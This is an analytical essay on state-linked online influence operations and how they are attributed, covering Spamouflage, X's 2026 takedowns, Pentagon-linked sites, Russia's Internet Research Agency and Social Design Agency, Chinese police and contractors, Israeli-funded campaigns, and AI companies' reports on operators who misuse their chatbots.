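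In August 2023, Meta said it had removed about 7,700 Facebook accounts and more than 900 Pages belonging to Spamouflage, and had found links to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. US prosecutors had charged Chinese police officers with running fake accounts that April. Meta also found the same pattern of shifts and meal breaks among clusters of operators in different parts of China. It linked the network to activity on more than 50 platforms and forums, including small ones where few people would have seen the posts. Meta's finding about law enforcement was much more specific than "operating from China", but outsiders could not inspect the technical records behind it.

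The network made little effort to sound American in many of its early posts, but this changed as US elections approached. Axios' *Chinese-linked online network is stoking U.S. political divisions* (2024) reports that the network rarely mentioned US elections directly in 2020, began to engage with them before the 2022 midterms and did so more from mid-2023. In 2024, Graphika identified 15 accounts on X and one on TikTok that claimed to belong to Americans or US-focused activists, along with a persona posing as a news outlet. At least five of the accounts explicitly claimed to belong to American voters.

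One of these personas, "Harlan", had a smiling profile picture that analysts thought was AI-generated. He first gave his age as 29, but a few months later he claimed to be 31 and from Florida, according to Fortune (2024). Only someone who had seen the earlier profile would have had reason to notice the change. The network had little success overall, but one of its TikTok videos reached 1.5 million views before the platform removed the account, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

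Researchers without access to a platform's records often attribute accounts to Spamouflage because they resemble earlier Spamouflage accounts. DFRLab's *Inauthentic Chinese X accounts amplifying Trump shooting and Biden withdrawal conspiracy theories* (2024) describes a network whose behaviour and content "resemble those of Spamouflage Dragon", including AI-generated images that had also appeared in the older operation. Shared images are decent evidence that two networks are connected, but weaker evidence that the same people run both, since one contractor can copy another. When researchers apply a label by resemblance, it can gradually come to cover several separate operations.

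On 30 October 2026, four days before the US midterms, Graphika reported that accounts likely linked to China were again posing as US voters on X and questioning the integrity of elections. ABC News' *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (2026), an Associated Press story, gives some of the evidence. One account appeared to have replaced a Spamouflage account that X had removed. Four others with a history of Spamouflage activity were amplifying personas styled as supporters of President Trump. These histories are stronger evidence of a link to the older network than a similar tone would be.

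Graphika also flagged an account with more than 200,000 followers that presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but had begun posting pro-China and divisive American material. Graphika could not tell whether someone had hijacked the account or the original owner had sold it. The follower count is therefore weak evidence of the operation's success, because the followers had presumably signed up for a blog about the Philippines.

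Liu Chang, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China "has never and will never interfere in the U.S. elections". This was a general denial of state interference that did not address any of the accounts. Graphika's wording, "likely linked to China", could include operators acting without direct orders, so the denial does not directly contradict the finding.

Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub and has tracked the network for years, told the AP that Spamouflage was "famously bad at mimicking real Americans" and that there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He thought it was more effective at suppressing speech, because its accounts often harass members of the Chinese diaspora. DFRLab's *China-linked Spamouflage targets Tibetan parliament-in-exile elections* (2026) describes another campaign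 against people Beijing regards as opponents, in an election for 45 parliamentary seats.

Linvill's distinction matters because harassment doesn't need a large audience. A dissident who receives five hundred insults may stop posting even if nobody else reads them. Flooding search results can also work even if the posts persuade nobody and get no likes. In January 2026, Nikita Bier, then X's head of product, wrote that the Chinese government filled the platform's search results with pornography during political unrest, using a pool of 5 to 10 million old accounts. Bier gave no evidence, and ordinary sex and gambling spam is common in Chinese-language searches anyway.

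### X's disclosures in 2026

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of roughly 200,000 accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*, Fox Business). The company was concerned that 200 of the accounts had posted about AI and energy in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate". Some claimed that AI data centres were raising household electricity bills and straining the grid, and others posted AI-generated cartoons of data-centre operators growing rich at the public's expense.

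Of the farm's 200,000 accounts, 200 had posted on the subject that made the news. X published some screenshots but did not name any accounts, say what the others had been doing, or publish the evidence that connected the farm to China. It also did not say whether "Chinese" meant the government, a contractor or a seller of fake engagement based in China. A farm of that size could consist mostly of commercial spam accounts that one customer hired for a few days.

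Linvill checked what he could using a Clemson archive that keeps data from accounts after X suspends them, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026). One of X's screenshots showed an obscure hashtag, "capacityauction", which refers to the auctions that a US grid operator holds to secure future electricity supply. A search for the hashtag returned 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and many of the posts linked to local news about the auction. Linvill identified at least 59 accounts with no engagement and called the affair a "non-story".

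"No real humans saw these posts about data centers," Linvill said. His claim is slightly stronger than his data support, because people can read a post without reacting to it, and a search for one hashtag would miss accounts that never used it. But at least 59 of the 200 accounts is a substantial sample, and it shows no sign that the campaign succeeded. X's announcement, by contrast, received 3.2 million views within days.

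Some outside evidence supported the link to China. TechSpot's *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears* (2026) found that at least two of X's example images had already appeared in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). That report described banning users who wrote their instructions in Simplified Chinese and probably worked from China. They had generated posts about US data centres while posing as Americans. The two companies hold different records, so the overlap strengthens the case for a Chinese origin. But the two findings are not fully independent, since X could have started from OpenAI's report. The overlap also provides no evidence about the rest of the farm.

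Many Americans were already making the posts' main complaint, and TechSpot cited reporting that electricity prices had indeed risen sharply near data centres. X called the debate legitimate. The foreign operators joined a debate that already existed, so their involvement is no reason to suspect the people who began it.

X's second disclosure gave even less detail. On 14 October, the company said it had suspended 13,000 accounts linked to Iran, China and Russia. Sunil (2026), in *X suspends 13,000 accounts linked to alleged foreign influence operations*, quotes X as saying that the accounts had posted and amplified political content about candidates and public figures "across the political spectrum", and that it had found them through "proactive sweeps and investigations". X attributed the accounts to three suspected operations, according to Zócalo's *X suspende 13 mil cuentas vinculadas a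 Irán, Rusia y China* (2026).

X did not say how many accounts it had linked to each country. One country could account for 12,900 of them and the other two for 50 each, so statements about "Russian" or "Iranian" activity based on the total could be badly wrong. In 2021, by contrast, Twitter gave a figure for a single country when it disclosed that it had suspended 238 accounts operating from Iran.

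### The networks linked to the Pentagon

The US military has run fake accounts too. In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta removed well over 100 accounts that had promoted American views in the Middle East and Central Asia. The Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika analysed them that August in *Unheard Voice*. In *Fewer Bots, More Ads* (2026), Renée DiResta, who co-wrote that report, describes the accounts using tactics much like those of other states: AI-generated faces, invented media outlets and coordinated tweets.

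Many of the posts repeated familiar US positions, but a few spread wild rumours, including a claim that the bodies of Afghan refugees had come back from Iran with organs missing. Some personas shared links to websites sponsored, according to their small print, by US Central Command, the military command for the region. The accounts attracted almost no engagement. Most of this material was in regional languages, so the case serves here more as a test of equal treatment than as an example of English-language propaganda.

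The public evidence for who ran the accounts was incomplete. Twitter gave the "presumptive countries of origin" as the United States and Britain, and Meta gave the United States. A persona that links to a Central Command website could in principle belong to an admirer, as could an account that retweets a Chinese ambassador. That September, the Washington Post reported that Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy, had ordered a review of the military's online influence work. In November, Meta reported links to individuals associated with the US military. Together these reports make military involvement very probable, but the researchers still could not determine which contractors had run which accounts.

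According to DiResta, the review was prompted by concern that fake personas could damage American credibility even when their posts were true. The method seems to have changed since then. In 2026, after the Intercept had identified two Pentagon-linked news sites, DiResta found a wider group of at least seven, including an English-language site about space. The sites carried a vague notice of US government funding that readers had to look for, and they seem to have promoted themselves with paid advertising rather than fake accounts. Posts by the main accounts on X had more than 67 million views in total. One outlet's Spanish account had over 56 million views, while its English account, which posted similar content apparently without advertising, had 2,426.

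DiResta traced these sites without any platform's private records. Four of them shared a Google tracking container, a piece of code for managing a website's analytics and advertising tags, with an older site that named Central Command as its sponsor. Google's public register of advertisers showed that General Dynamics Information Technology, the contractor for the military's original programme of such websites in 2008, was running advertisements for all seven. DiResta added that this did not prove who commissioned or controlled the articles. The code and the advertisements connect the sites to a contractor whose history makes the Pentagon the obvious client. This is stronger evidence than Spamouflage researchers usually have when they rely on resemblance.

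### An Israeli contractor

In May 2024, Meta removed an Israeli network of 510 Facebook accounts, along with some Pages and Instagram accounts, that mainly targeted people in the United States and Canada. The operators used identities closer to the "American voter" persona, posing as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens. They commented on the war in Gaza under posts by politicians and news organisations, and some real users replied that the comments were propaganda.

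Meta attributed the network to STOIC, a political marketing firm in Tel Aviv, and banned the firm, but did not name a client. The following month, the New York Times, citing sources and documents, reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had commissioned the campaign for about $2 million. The ministry denied this. Meta's announcement alone justified calling the operation Israeli, but it did not show that the government was behind it.

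### What the record leaves out

A country-by-country count of the networks in these announcements would be misleading, because it would include only the operations that a company looked for, found and chose to announce.

Investigators find networks through mistakes such as shared phones, copied text, accounts created in batches or a persona whose age differs between profiles. Operators who make fewer mistakes are less likely to be caught, so removed networks are probably cruder than the ones that survive, though nobody knows by how much. Most removed networks can fairly be described as clumsy, but there is no good way to test whether the same is true of undetected ones.

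Early removal also makes networks look less effective. Linvill suspected that the data-centre accounts had no engagement because X suspended them before they could gather any followers. If so, their failure is poor evidence of what the same operators could do on a platform that did not suspend them.

Companies also decide what to look for and what to publish, and those decisions can be political or commercial, as a case in India shows. In August 2022, Twitter shared data on 1,198 removed accounts and listed India as their presumptive country of origin. Many posed as Kashmiris and praised the Indian Army. The Stanford researchers noticed that the posts fitted the aims of the Chinar Corps, the army formation in the Kashmir Valley, but did not attribute the network to it. A year later, the Washington Post reported that Facebook's investigators had traced a network of fake accounts to the corps,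 and that the company's executives in India had resisted removing it for fear of the government's reaction. The removal took about a year. India was a huge market for Facebook, and the authorities there could arrest its staff. Removing Chinese accounts carried much less risk of that kind because China had blocked the site.

Operations that break no rule on fake accounts don't appear in the record of takedowns. The seven Pentagon-linked sites paid for views and so reached far more feeds than the personas of 2022. Meta flagged several of their advertisements for lacking a required disclaimer, but that is an advertising violation and would not put a network on a list of influence operations. A count of takedowns would therefore suggest that American activity had fallen since 2022, when it may only have moved to paid advertising.

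Platforms' counts can also be too high. X's total of 200,000 accounts may include many that never had anything to do with politics. X hasn't said how it decided which accounts belonged together, which readers need to know to assess the total.

### The loss of shared data

For several years, outsiders could check at least some of this. Twitter began publishing archives of state-linked networks in October 2018. The files listed each removed account's creation date and follower numbers, and each tweet's time, hashtags, and like and retweet counts. Dube, an independent researcher, studied the 2020 network using only these files. But in the 2019 and 2020 cases, Twitter released data on only the core accounts, so outsiders could not test whether the 350,000 accounts in the much larger outer layers belonged to the operations.

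Twitter later switched to sharing data with a group of vetted researchers, the Twitter Moderation Research Consortium. On 26 October 2022 it gave them data on the six Chinese and Iranian networks aimed at the US midterms. Elon Musk bought the company the next day. DiResta described the August 2026 announcement as X's first public takedown in years.

| Removal | Accounts announced | Stated link | What outsiders received |
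|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter, August 2019 | 936, plus about 200,000 | Chinese state | Posts of the 936 |
| Twitter, June 2020 | 23,750, plus about 150,000 | Chinese Communist Party | Posts of the 23,750 |
| Twitter and Meta, summer 2022 | Well over 100 | United States; Twitter also named Britain | Data for Stanford and Graphika |
| Meta, August 2023 | About 7,700 on Facebook | People associated with Chinese law enforcement | A written report with examples |
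| X, August 2026 | About 200,000 | "Suspected Chinese" | A short statement and screenshots |
| X, October 2026 | 13,000 | Iran, China and Russia | A statement with no count by country |

The researchers who used the data have also dispersed. Between 2019 and 2024, the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and influence operations. They covered networks linked to political parties, public relations firms and governments, including those of Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and Egypt. In 2024, after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas over the observatory's work on elections, Stanford let the contracts of several staff lapse, including DiResta's. News reports described this as the observatory's closure. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory and said its child safety work would continue, but the regular analysis of takedowns ended.

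The US government has cut back too. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes how the administration dismantled federal centres that tracked foreign operations. Outsiders now depend more on archives they build themselves. Linvill could check X's claim only because Clemson had kept posts that X had removed.

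### The censorship dispute

Critics of this research, mostly American conservatives, say it helped the government suppress lawful speech. The US constitution bars officials from ordering a platform to delete a citizen's opinions. But an official can send a post to a friendly research group, which can pass it to a platform. If the platform removes it, the official has got the result without giving an order. Sarah Rogers, the State Department's under secretary for public diplomacy, made a version of this charge in 2026. She said documents from the department's now-closed Global Engagement Center showed it was "heavily involved" in "censorship-by-proxy" during the 2020 election.

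The supposed proxy was the Election Integrity Partnership, which the Stanford observatory had started and DiResta had helped run. DiResta answered with the full documents. The center had sent the partnership 15 tips relevant to its election work, 13 of which mentioned foreign state media. After its own analysis, the partnership thought nine were worth raising with a platform. The platforms made their own decisions and ignored some of what it sent. DiResta wrote that none of the tips included a request to censor anyone.

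DiResta is defending her own work, but the specific charge of mass censorship looks weak when it rests on fifteen tips, mostly about foreign state media. Her reply answers the wider complaint less fully. Researchers who send a company a post that may break its rules can expect that it might be removed, even if they never ask for that. The partnership also reported posts by Americans about how the election was being run. By its own account, platforms acted on about 35 per cent of the links it reported, mostly by adding labels, and removed 13 per cent. People can reasonably object to a university group doing this, especially one in contact with federal agencies, without believing that it took orders from them. The Supreme Court did not settle the matter in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), because it rejected a challenge to the government's contacts with platforms on the grounds that the plaintiffs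 lacked standing to sue.

The same institution also analyzed takedowns, but this was different work. Twitter or Meta had already decided to remove a network before the Stanford researchers described it, and publishing the removed posts made them easier for the public to examine. Some of the reports, such as *Unheard Voice*, embarrassed the US government. Outside access to the evidence is one of the few protections against companies and officials quietly labeling inconvenient speech as foreign.

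Rogers welcomed X's August announcement as "a shift toward counterspeech and exposure as a preferred propaganda response". DiResta replied that the observatory and the old Twitter had exposed propaganda for years; they had also published the posts.

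## Leaked documents, court records and contracts

Payrolls, minutes, invoices and contracts can show who employs the people behind fake accounts, which a platform's records often can't. A fair number of these documents are now public, because prosecutors seized some, insiders leaked others, and American law required a few companies to file theirs. They are the best evidence of what sponsors ordered and paid for, but weaker evidence of results, since many of the figures come from people who wanted the sponsor to keep paying. Prosecutors also pick the passages that help their case, and no court has tried the Russians and Chinese accused in the cases below.

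### Staff and money at the Internet Research Agency

In February 2018, a US grand jury indicted thirteen Russians, the Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg and two companies that funded it. The U.S. Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, describes an ordinary-looking firm with hundreds of employees and departments for graphics, data analysis, IT and finance. By July 2016, more than eighty people worked on its "translator project", which focused on the United States.

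The firm called the people who ran its fake American accounts "specialists". They worked day and night shifts to suit US time zones and had a list of American holidays. In February 2016, they received an outline telling them to criticise Hillary Clinton and the other candidates, "except Sanders and Trump". That September, a reviewer complained that the Facebook group "Secured Borders" had too few posts attacking Clinton and told the specialist responsible that it was "imperative to intensify" the criticism. Readers of the group could not have learned from its posts that a supervisor wanted more criticism of Clinton.

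The best financial figures come from a second case, against the operation's chief accountant, Elena Khusyaynova. Holt (2018), in *Criminal Complaint*, summarised the FBI's evidence that she had kept the books for Project Lakhta, the wider programme that included the agency. Her budgets covered office rent, rubbish collection, proxy servers, Facebook advertising and payments to "activists". Actual spending was about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. Proposed budgets from January 2016 to June 2018 totalled more than $35 million.

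Project Lakhta's $35 million also covered work aimed at audiences in Russia, Ukraine and the European Union, as well as several news companies. Holt noted that only some of the project's activities concerned the United States, and gave no separate total for them. For the first half of 2018, the accountant listed about $60,000 for Facebook advertisements, $6,000 for Instagram and $18,000 for bloggers and Twitter accounts. Together these made up less than 1 per cent of a proposed budget of over $10 million.

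The complaint also shows how staff turned orders into posts. In August 2017, staff working on "Secured Borders" assigned themes to American news articles, wrote instructions for using them and noted whether someone had approved the instructions. For an article on John McCain's doubts about a border wall, the instruction was to portray him as an "old geezer". Another instruction was to urge conservatives to vote for a Democrat against Paul Ryan, the Republican Speaker of the House. An analyst who saw only the posts might have attributed that one to a disillusioned Republican.

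The agency measured itself by audience size, likes, comments and reposts, and some of its numbers were large. One anti-immigration page, "Stop A.I." (for "All Invaders"), reached about 1.39 million people in a week in July 2017, and 130,851 of them engaged with it. A Twitter account posing as the Tennessee Republican Party gained more than 100,000 followers. Advertisements for pro-Trump rallies in Florida reached 59,000 Facebook users, of whom 8,300 clicked. Irina Kaverzina, one of the defendants, boasted to a relative that "the Americans believed that it was written by their people". None of this measures whether the posts changed anyone's opinion.

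Prosecutors dropped the charges against the two funding companies in March 2020, shortly before a trial that would have tested some of the evidence in the indictment. But Yevgeny Prigozhin, the businessman who controlled those companies and had long denied any connection to the agency, said in 2023 that he had founded it and run it for a long time. He was prone to boasting by then, but his admission fits the financial records. The link to the Russian state is weaker in this case. The U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Prigozhin's companies held government contracts but did not allege that a government official had ordered the work.

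### Orders from the Kremlin

The evidence of who gave the orders is much better for the Social Design Agency (SDA), a Moscow public relations firm. SDA helped run Doppelganger, an operation that copied the websites of outlets such as the Washington Post and Fox News, filled the copies with pro-Russian articles, and used fake accounts and advertisements to bring in readers. An FBI agent described SDA's records in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), part of a request to seize 32 web domains.

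SDA's founder, Ilya Gambashidze, took notes on at least twenty meetings connected with Russia's Presidential Administration between April 2022 and April 2023. He recorded how someone he called "SVK" reacted to propaganda ideas, with verdicts such as "well received" or "need to work". In July 2022, the group talked SVK into targeting five countries, but SVK changed his mind and called it "an impossible task", so they concentrated on Germany. A note from January 2023 reads, "They are expecting fake news from us every day."

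The FBI concluded that SVK was Sergei Vladilenovich Kiriyenko, the administration's first deputy chief of staff. This is a strong inference from the initials, the content of the notes and other records. A contractor would have less reason to exaggerate his access to powerful people in his own notes than elsewhere, and even less reason to record that his patron had turned him down. SDA also had at least 27 invoices for translation work, and the names of the translated files appear to match headlines on the cloned sites. One file from December 2023 was called "Middle East Coalition of US Allies Crumbles", and an article with almost the same title appeared on the fake Washington Post site.

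SDA's plans for the United States have to be read more cautiously. One proposal was for 200 Twitter accounts, four in each state, two active and two dormant. The active ones would pose as local political activists, and the network was to gain a million followers within a year. If only the 100 active accounts gained followers, they would have needed an average of 10,000 each, which few new accounts with invented owners achieve. In another plan, SDA asked for "perishable" accounts for comment threads, presumably because it expected the platforms to remove them. These proposals are good evidence of what SDA wanted to do and sell, but they don't show that the 200 accounts ever existed.

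The accounts in a bot farm at RT, the Russian state broadcaster, certainly existed, but the role of people higher up the chain of command is harder to establish. The U.S. Department of Justice announced in July 2024 that investigators had identified 968 accounts on X (*Justice Department Leads Efforts Among Federal, International, and Private Sector Partners*). According to the department, a deputy editor-in-chief at RT had organised the development of the software in 2022. It said that the next year an officer of the FSB, Russia's security service, set up a private intelligence organisation whose members included RT staff and had access to the bot farm. The department also said that the Kremlin approved this organisation and helped to pay for it, but did not specify the amount.

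Talking Points Memo's *Feds Say They've Unraveled A Russian Bot Network* explains how the FBI traced the accounts to RT. An unnamed US government agency gave the FBI a tip that named two RT employees. The FBI then obtained the accounts' email addresses from X, found who had registered the email domains, and followed a series of recovery addresses to one with a telephone number belonging to one of the two employees. That is solid evidence of a link to RT, but the public evidence for the Kremlin's approval and the FSB's role seems to rest on the tip, which outsiders can't examine.

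The software, Meliorator, had a control panel where operators created false identities, called "souls", and assigned them actions, called "thoughts", such as liking or reposting. The FBI's *State-Sponsored Russian Media Leverages Meliorator Software for Foreign Malign Influence Activity* (2024), written with Dutch and Canadian agencies, describes three kinds of soul. Some had a full profile with an AI-generated photograph and did most of the posting. Others had almost empty profiles and only gave likes. A third kind, built from data collected elsewhere, gained followers and amplified other accounts. To an outsider, these could look like three unrelated groups of users. The program gave each account an internet address that matched its supposed home, but it gave all of them the same browser signature, which a platform could use to find them.

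This effort produced little that the public can see. One account, posing as a Minneapolis resident named "Ricardo Abbott", posted a video of President Putin describing parts of Poland, Ukraine and Lithuania as gifts from Russian forces. Talking Points Memo noted that the account had 23 followers, and the FBI gave no audience figures for the hundreds of others. X had suspended many of the accounts before the government acted.

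### What contractors report to their clients

In autumn 2024, journalists and researchers received a separate leak of SDA's files, more than 2,700 documents according to CREST's *The Deceptors*. *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025) drew on more than 3,000. The files include SDA's figures on its own performance. In them, according to VSquare, SDA claimed that its "Russian Digital Army" generated 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024.

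That would be about 280,000 comments a day. SDA's records list eight "commentators" and a "bot farm operator", so each commentator would have had to write some 35,000 comments a day. If the comments existed, software must have produced nearly all of them. An earlier SDA plan, quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice affidavit, set a target of 60,000 comments a month for France and Germany combined. The later claim is about 140 times that rate. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different countries, so they don't contradict each other. Even if the larger figure is true, it measures only SDA's output.

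The firm's quotas worked in the same way. One project for Germany and France required 60 cartoons and 180 memes. Euromaidan Press described a promotional video that listed the same numbers as monthly output, in which Gambashidze apparently addressed clients in the Russian government. SDA also told them that 24 employees monitored more than a thousand opinion leaders every day. Clients can count memes far more easily than they can check whether the memes changed anyone's mind, which may be why the firm sold its work by the piece.

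CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* (2025) provides a useful outside measurement. It combined 480 leaked screenshots of Facebook's advertising tool with more than 8,000 advertisements that researchers had already detected. It estimated that, after the EU imposed sanctions on SDA in July 2023, the firm's advertisements in the European Union drew over 123,000 clicks and earned Meta at least $338,000, or roughly $2.75 a click. Most of this campaign wasn't in English, and clicks and comments measure different things. Still, each click means that a person, or at least a device, responded to an advertisement, and the total is modest next to the 33.9 million comments.

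SDA also used the work of the researchers and journalists who exposed its operation as evidence of success. An internal document summarised fifteen publications about Doppelganger, by Meta, the Washington Post, Le Monde and others, and presented the West's countermeasures as a sign that it was worried by "the effectiveness of the project". This is a reason to avoid calling an operation powerful merely because it was large or Russian. Publicising such operations is still worthwhile, since exposure also led to sanctions and seized domains.

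The Kremlin may not have seen through such reports. Jukes, in *Engineering Human Souls*, quotes a September 2023 record in which Sofia Zakharova, a Presidential Administration official, said that a new team had invented a story about child abductions and that "the Americans seriously published it. That's a success." She counted publication itself as the result. SDA also kept dashboards of public opinion, which the FBI described as a measure of the campaign's impact. But opinion on Ukraine changes with the war, energy prices and domestic politics, so without a comparison group SDA could take credit for any shift in the direction it wanted.

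Zakharova's remark comes from a newer batch of files. RFE/RL's *Kremlin-Backed Disinformation Unit Tied To Zelenskyy Dubai Apartment Hoax* says that the news outlet Delfi Estonia obtained them from a communications platform used by employees of SDA and the Kremlin. Messages between SDA and the Kremlin are stronger evidence of a working relationship than notes written by the contractor alone. The batch includes SDA's 2026 plans for Europe and Armenia, which Mikhail Khodorkovsky, an exiled opponent of Putin, published in translation in *Projects 2026*. His opposition gives him an interest in the contents, though several news organisations worked on the same leak. Like the American proposals, the 2026 plans don't show what SDA carried out.

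### Chinese police and a Chinese contractor

In April 2023, the U.S. Department of Justice charged 34 officers of China's Ministry of Public Security, members of a unit called the "912 Special Project Working Group", with running fake accounts from a building in Beijing. SC Media reported that, according to the FBI, the unit worked around the clock in shifts of four to ten officers. The officers mainly targeted Chinese dissidents abroad, but they also posted about the origins of Covid, the war in Ukraine and the anniversary of George Floyd's death. Published reports on the case don't include a budget, and salaried police officers would produce fewer invoices than a contractor.

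The accounts combined American personas with Chinese content. In September 2021, for example, a Facebook user posted a video attacking a critic of the Chinese government who lived in New York, and an account named "Lacey Sutton" commented in Chinese, "He is really disgusting" (Stars and Stripes, 2023). The name sounds American, but the comment was evidently meant for people who read Chinese. Counting such accounts as English-language propaganda because of their profiles would overstate how much of it there was.

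Many of the profiles had no more than a dozen followers, judging by the screenshots that Engadget's *DOJ alleges China used a troll farm to target Chinese government critics* examined. The Internet Research Agency's standards would count that as failure. But the U.S. Department of Justice said that the unit tracked its officers' work and rewarded those who ran several personas without the platforms or other users noticing, so an officer could earn rewards with accounts that hardly anyone followed. Rewarding officers this way makes some sense for harassment, where the victim is the only reader who matters, but it gives them little reason to become persuasive.

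Prosecutors had internal records as well as the posts, so their charge is much more specific than most attributions to China. Meta later found that people linked to Chinese law enforcement were behind Spamouflage, which is consistent with the charge. No court has tested the records, though, because the officers were at large in Asia when the charges became public.

The documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company, look more impressive but support narrower conclusions. The New York Times reported on them in August 2025, and the 399 pages are now in the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security's archive, *The GoLaxy Documents*. GoLaxy grew out of an institute of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Its main product, the "GoPro Intelligent Propaganda System", was meant to help China win arguments against Western influence campaigns, as The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose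 China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) explains. The company said it gathered 1.8 million WeChat articles and four million X posts a day and used such data to build profiles of individuals, according to the Times report reproduced by the AI Incident Database.

Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson, the Vanderbilt researchers who released the files, wrote in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) that GoLaxy had already used its technology in Hong Kong and Taiwan and might be preparing to expand into the United States. The claim about the United States is weaker. Goldstein told The Record that he was alarmed to see photographs of Americans in the company's slides, but a firm can collect photographs and posts without publishing anything, and nobody seems to have matched the documents to a working network of English-language accounts. GoLaxy denied to the New York Times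 that it had built a bot network.

Much of the material also reads like a sales pitch to government customers. GoLaxy claimed that its system could already follow political events and target people "in real time". Defense One (2025) reported that there was no public confirmation of direct government control, although the researchers thought the company had worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies. In *Outsourcing Influence*, Ohlberg (2026) called the files "an unusually detailed view" of a Chinese company in this business. Ohlberg's earlier work on procurement notices makes it credible that Chinese agencies buy such services, but it can't show that this product worked as advertised.

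### Influencers in Israel's filings

Under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act, people who do political or publicity work for a foreign government must register with the Justice Department and disclose their contracts. In September 2025, a partner in the Washington firm Bridges Partners filed the U.S. Department of Justice's *Short Form Registration Statement* (2025) and named the client as the "Government of Israel through Havas Media Group Germany", so no one had to infer the sponsor from initials or telephone numbers.

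The work was a campaign called the "Esther Project", planned for June to November 2025. According to JTA (2025), Bridges planned to recruit three to six influencers at a time, each posting 25 to 30 pieces of content a month on Instagram, TikTok and other platforms. The plan allowed up to $250,000 a month for influencers' fees, production and agency costs, and a final $50,000 for ending the campaign and reporting on it.

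Many reports said that Israel was paying influencers about $7,000 a post, but that figure depends on whether the posting quota was for each influencer or for the whole group. Truthout's range of $6,143 to $7,372 assumed that the whole group would produce 75 to 90 posts, which implies a total of about $553,000. If each influencer was to post 25 to 30 times a month, as JTA understood the plan, five of them would have produced 375 to 450 posts in three months, at roughly $1,200 to $1,500 a post.

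It also comes from a plan, and Bridges's actual spending may have differed. The American Conservative examined a later filing and found that Bridges had paid consultants from a network of evangelical Christians close to President Trump. This doesn't rule out payments to social media stars, but it fits poorly with the idea of a fixed fee for every TikTok video.

The filing gives the least detail about the posts themselves. Responsible Statecraft's *DOJ asked to reveal names of Israeli influencers in US* put the number of influencers at 14 to 18 and reported that none had publicly acknowledged the work after five months. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, complained to the Justice Department that none had registered as a foreign agent. If they did post, their followers saw real people who, like the vlogger on a sponsored trip, had not disclosed who was paying them. Without the influencers'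 names, outsiders can't find the posts or count how many people saw them.

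## What AI companies report, and tests of AI-written propaganda

Leaked files and court papers often come to light years after the work they describe. AI companies can read similar material much sooner because some operators now draft it with a chatbot. When an operator asks ChatGPT to turn Russian talking points into natural English, or to tidy up a report for the boss, the text goes to OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the rival model Claude, ban the operators they catch and publish accounts of what those operators were doing.

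### What the companies can see

A social media platform usually sees a post only once it is public, while an AI company may have the instructions behind it, earlier drafts and many office documents. Anthropic caught Iranian users who had connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers but named their institutions and job titles in conversation with Claude. Investigators can also search the internet for text the model wrote, and an exact match links a post on X, for example, to a user who was typing in Russian.

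AI companies know much less about an influence operation after it goes live. Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes nine such operations, that it can't see what happens after that point. The companies' reports are therefore strong evidence of how operators make propaganda, fairly good evidence of who the operators are, and weaker evidence of who reads the propaganda.

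Both companies rate how far an operation has spread using the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, devised for the Brookings Institution in 2020. Category One means the content stayed in one community on one platform. By Category Three it has reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four mainstream media pick it up. An operation reaches Category Five if a celebrity or politician responds to the content or shares it, and Category Six if the content leads to a change of policy or a similar consequence.

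The scale tracks where a story spread, which can differ greatly from how many people saw it. In early 2026, OpenAI put a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Category Four because Argentine news sites had run some of its articles, although its Facebook posts typically drew fewer than ten reactions. A Russian operation was rated only Category Three, even though one of its tweets had over 150,000 views.

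### Posts for fake accounts

Much of the documented work is short text for social media, and most of that found few readers. None of OpenAI's first five cases, from China, Iran, Israel and Russia, scored above 2, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). When OpenAI (2025) reported again on an operation called Stop News, the operation's "Newstop Africa" account on X had 172 followers. Fifty of its YouTube videos with an AI newsreader drew about 255,000 views in total, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them further.

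The tweet with 150,000 views comes from the most useful comparison in these reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One of them generated seven English tweets with a single prompt, and six X accounts each posted a different one. The most viewed tweet appeared on an account with more than 600,000 followers. The least viewed, on an account with 827 followers, had 57 views.

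OpenAI concluded that follower numbers probably mattered more than the use of AI. Six tweets are a small sample, and the model wrote all of them, so they can't be compared with human-written tweets from the same accounts. Still, they show that text from the same model can reach a large audience or almost none, depending on who posts it.

The same report describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. Later that month, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. OpenAI searched for the hashtag named in the status report and found cartoons and videos attacking Takaichi. None of the videos had more than four views, and the most popular cartoon on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108.

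The user's other reports described hundreds of staff and a long list of ways to harass dissidents. According to one, the operators had filed thousands of complaints to get X to restrict the account of a critic, Hui Bo. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted the account, and copies of it were appearing in search results. If the claim is true, the police achieved more by misusing X's complaints system than by anything they published about Takaichi.

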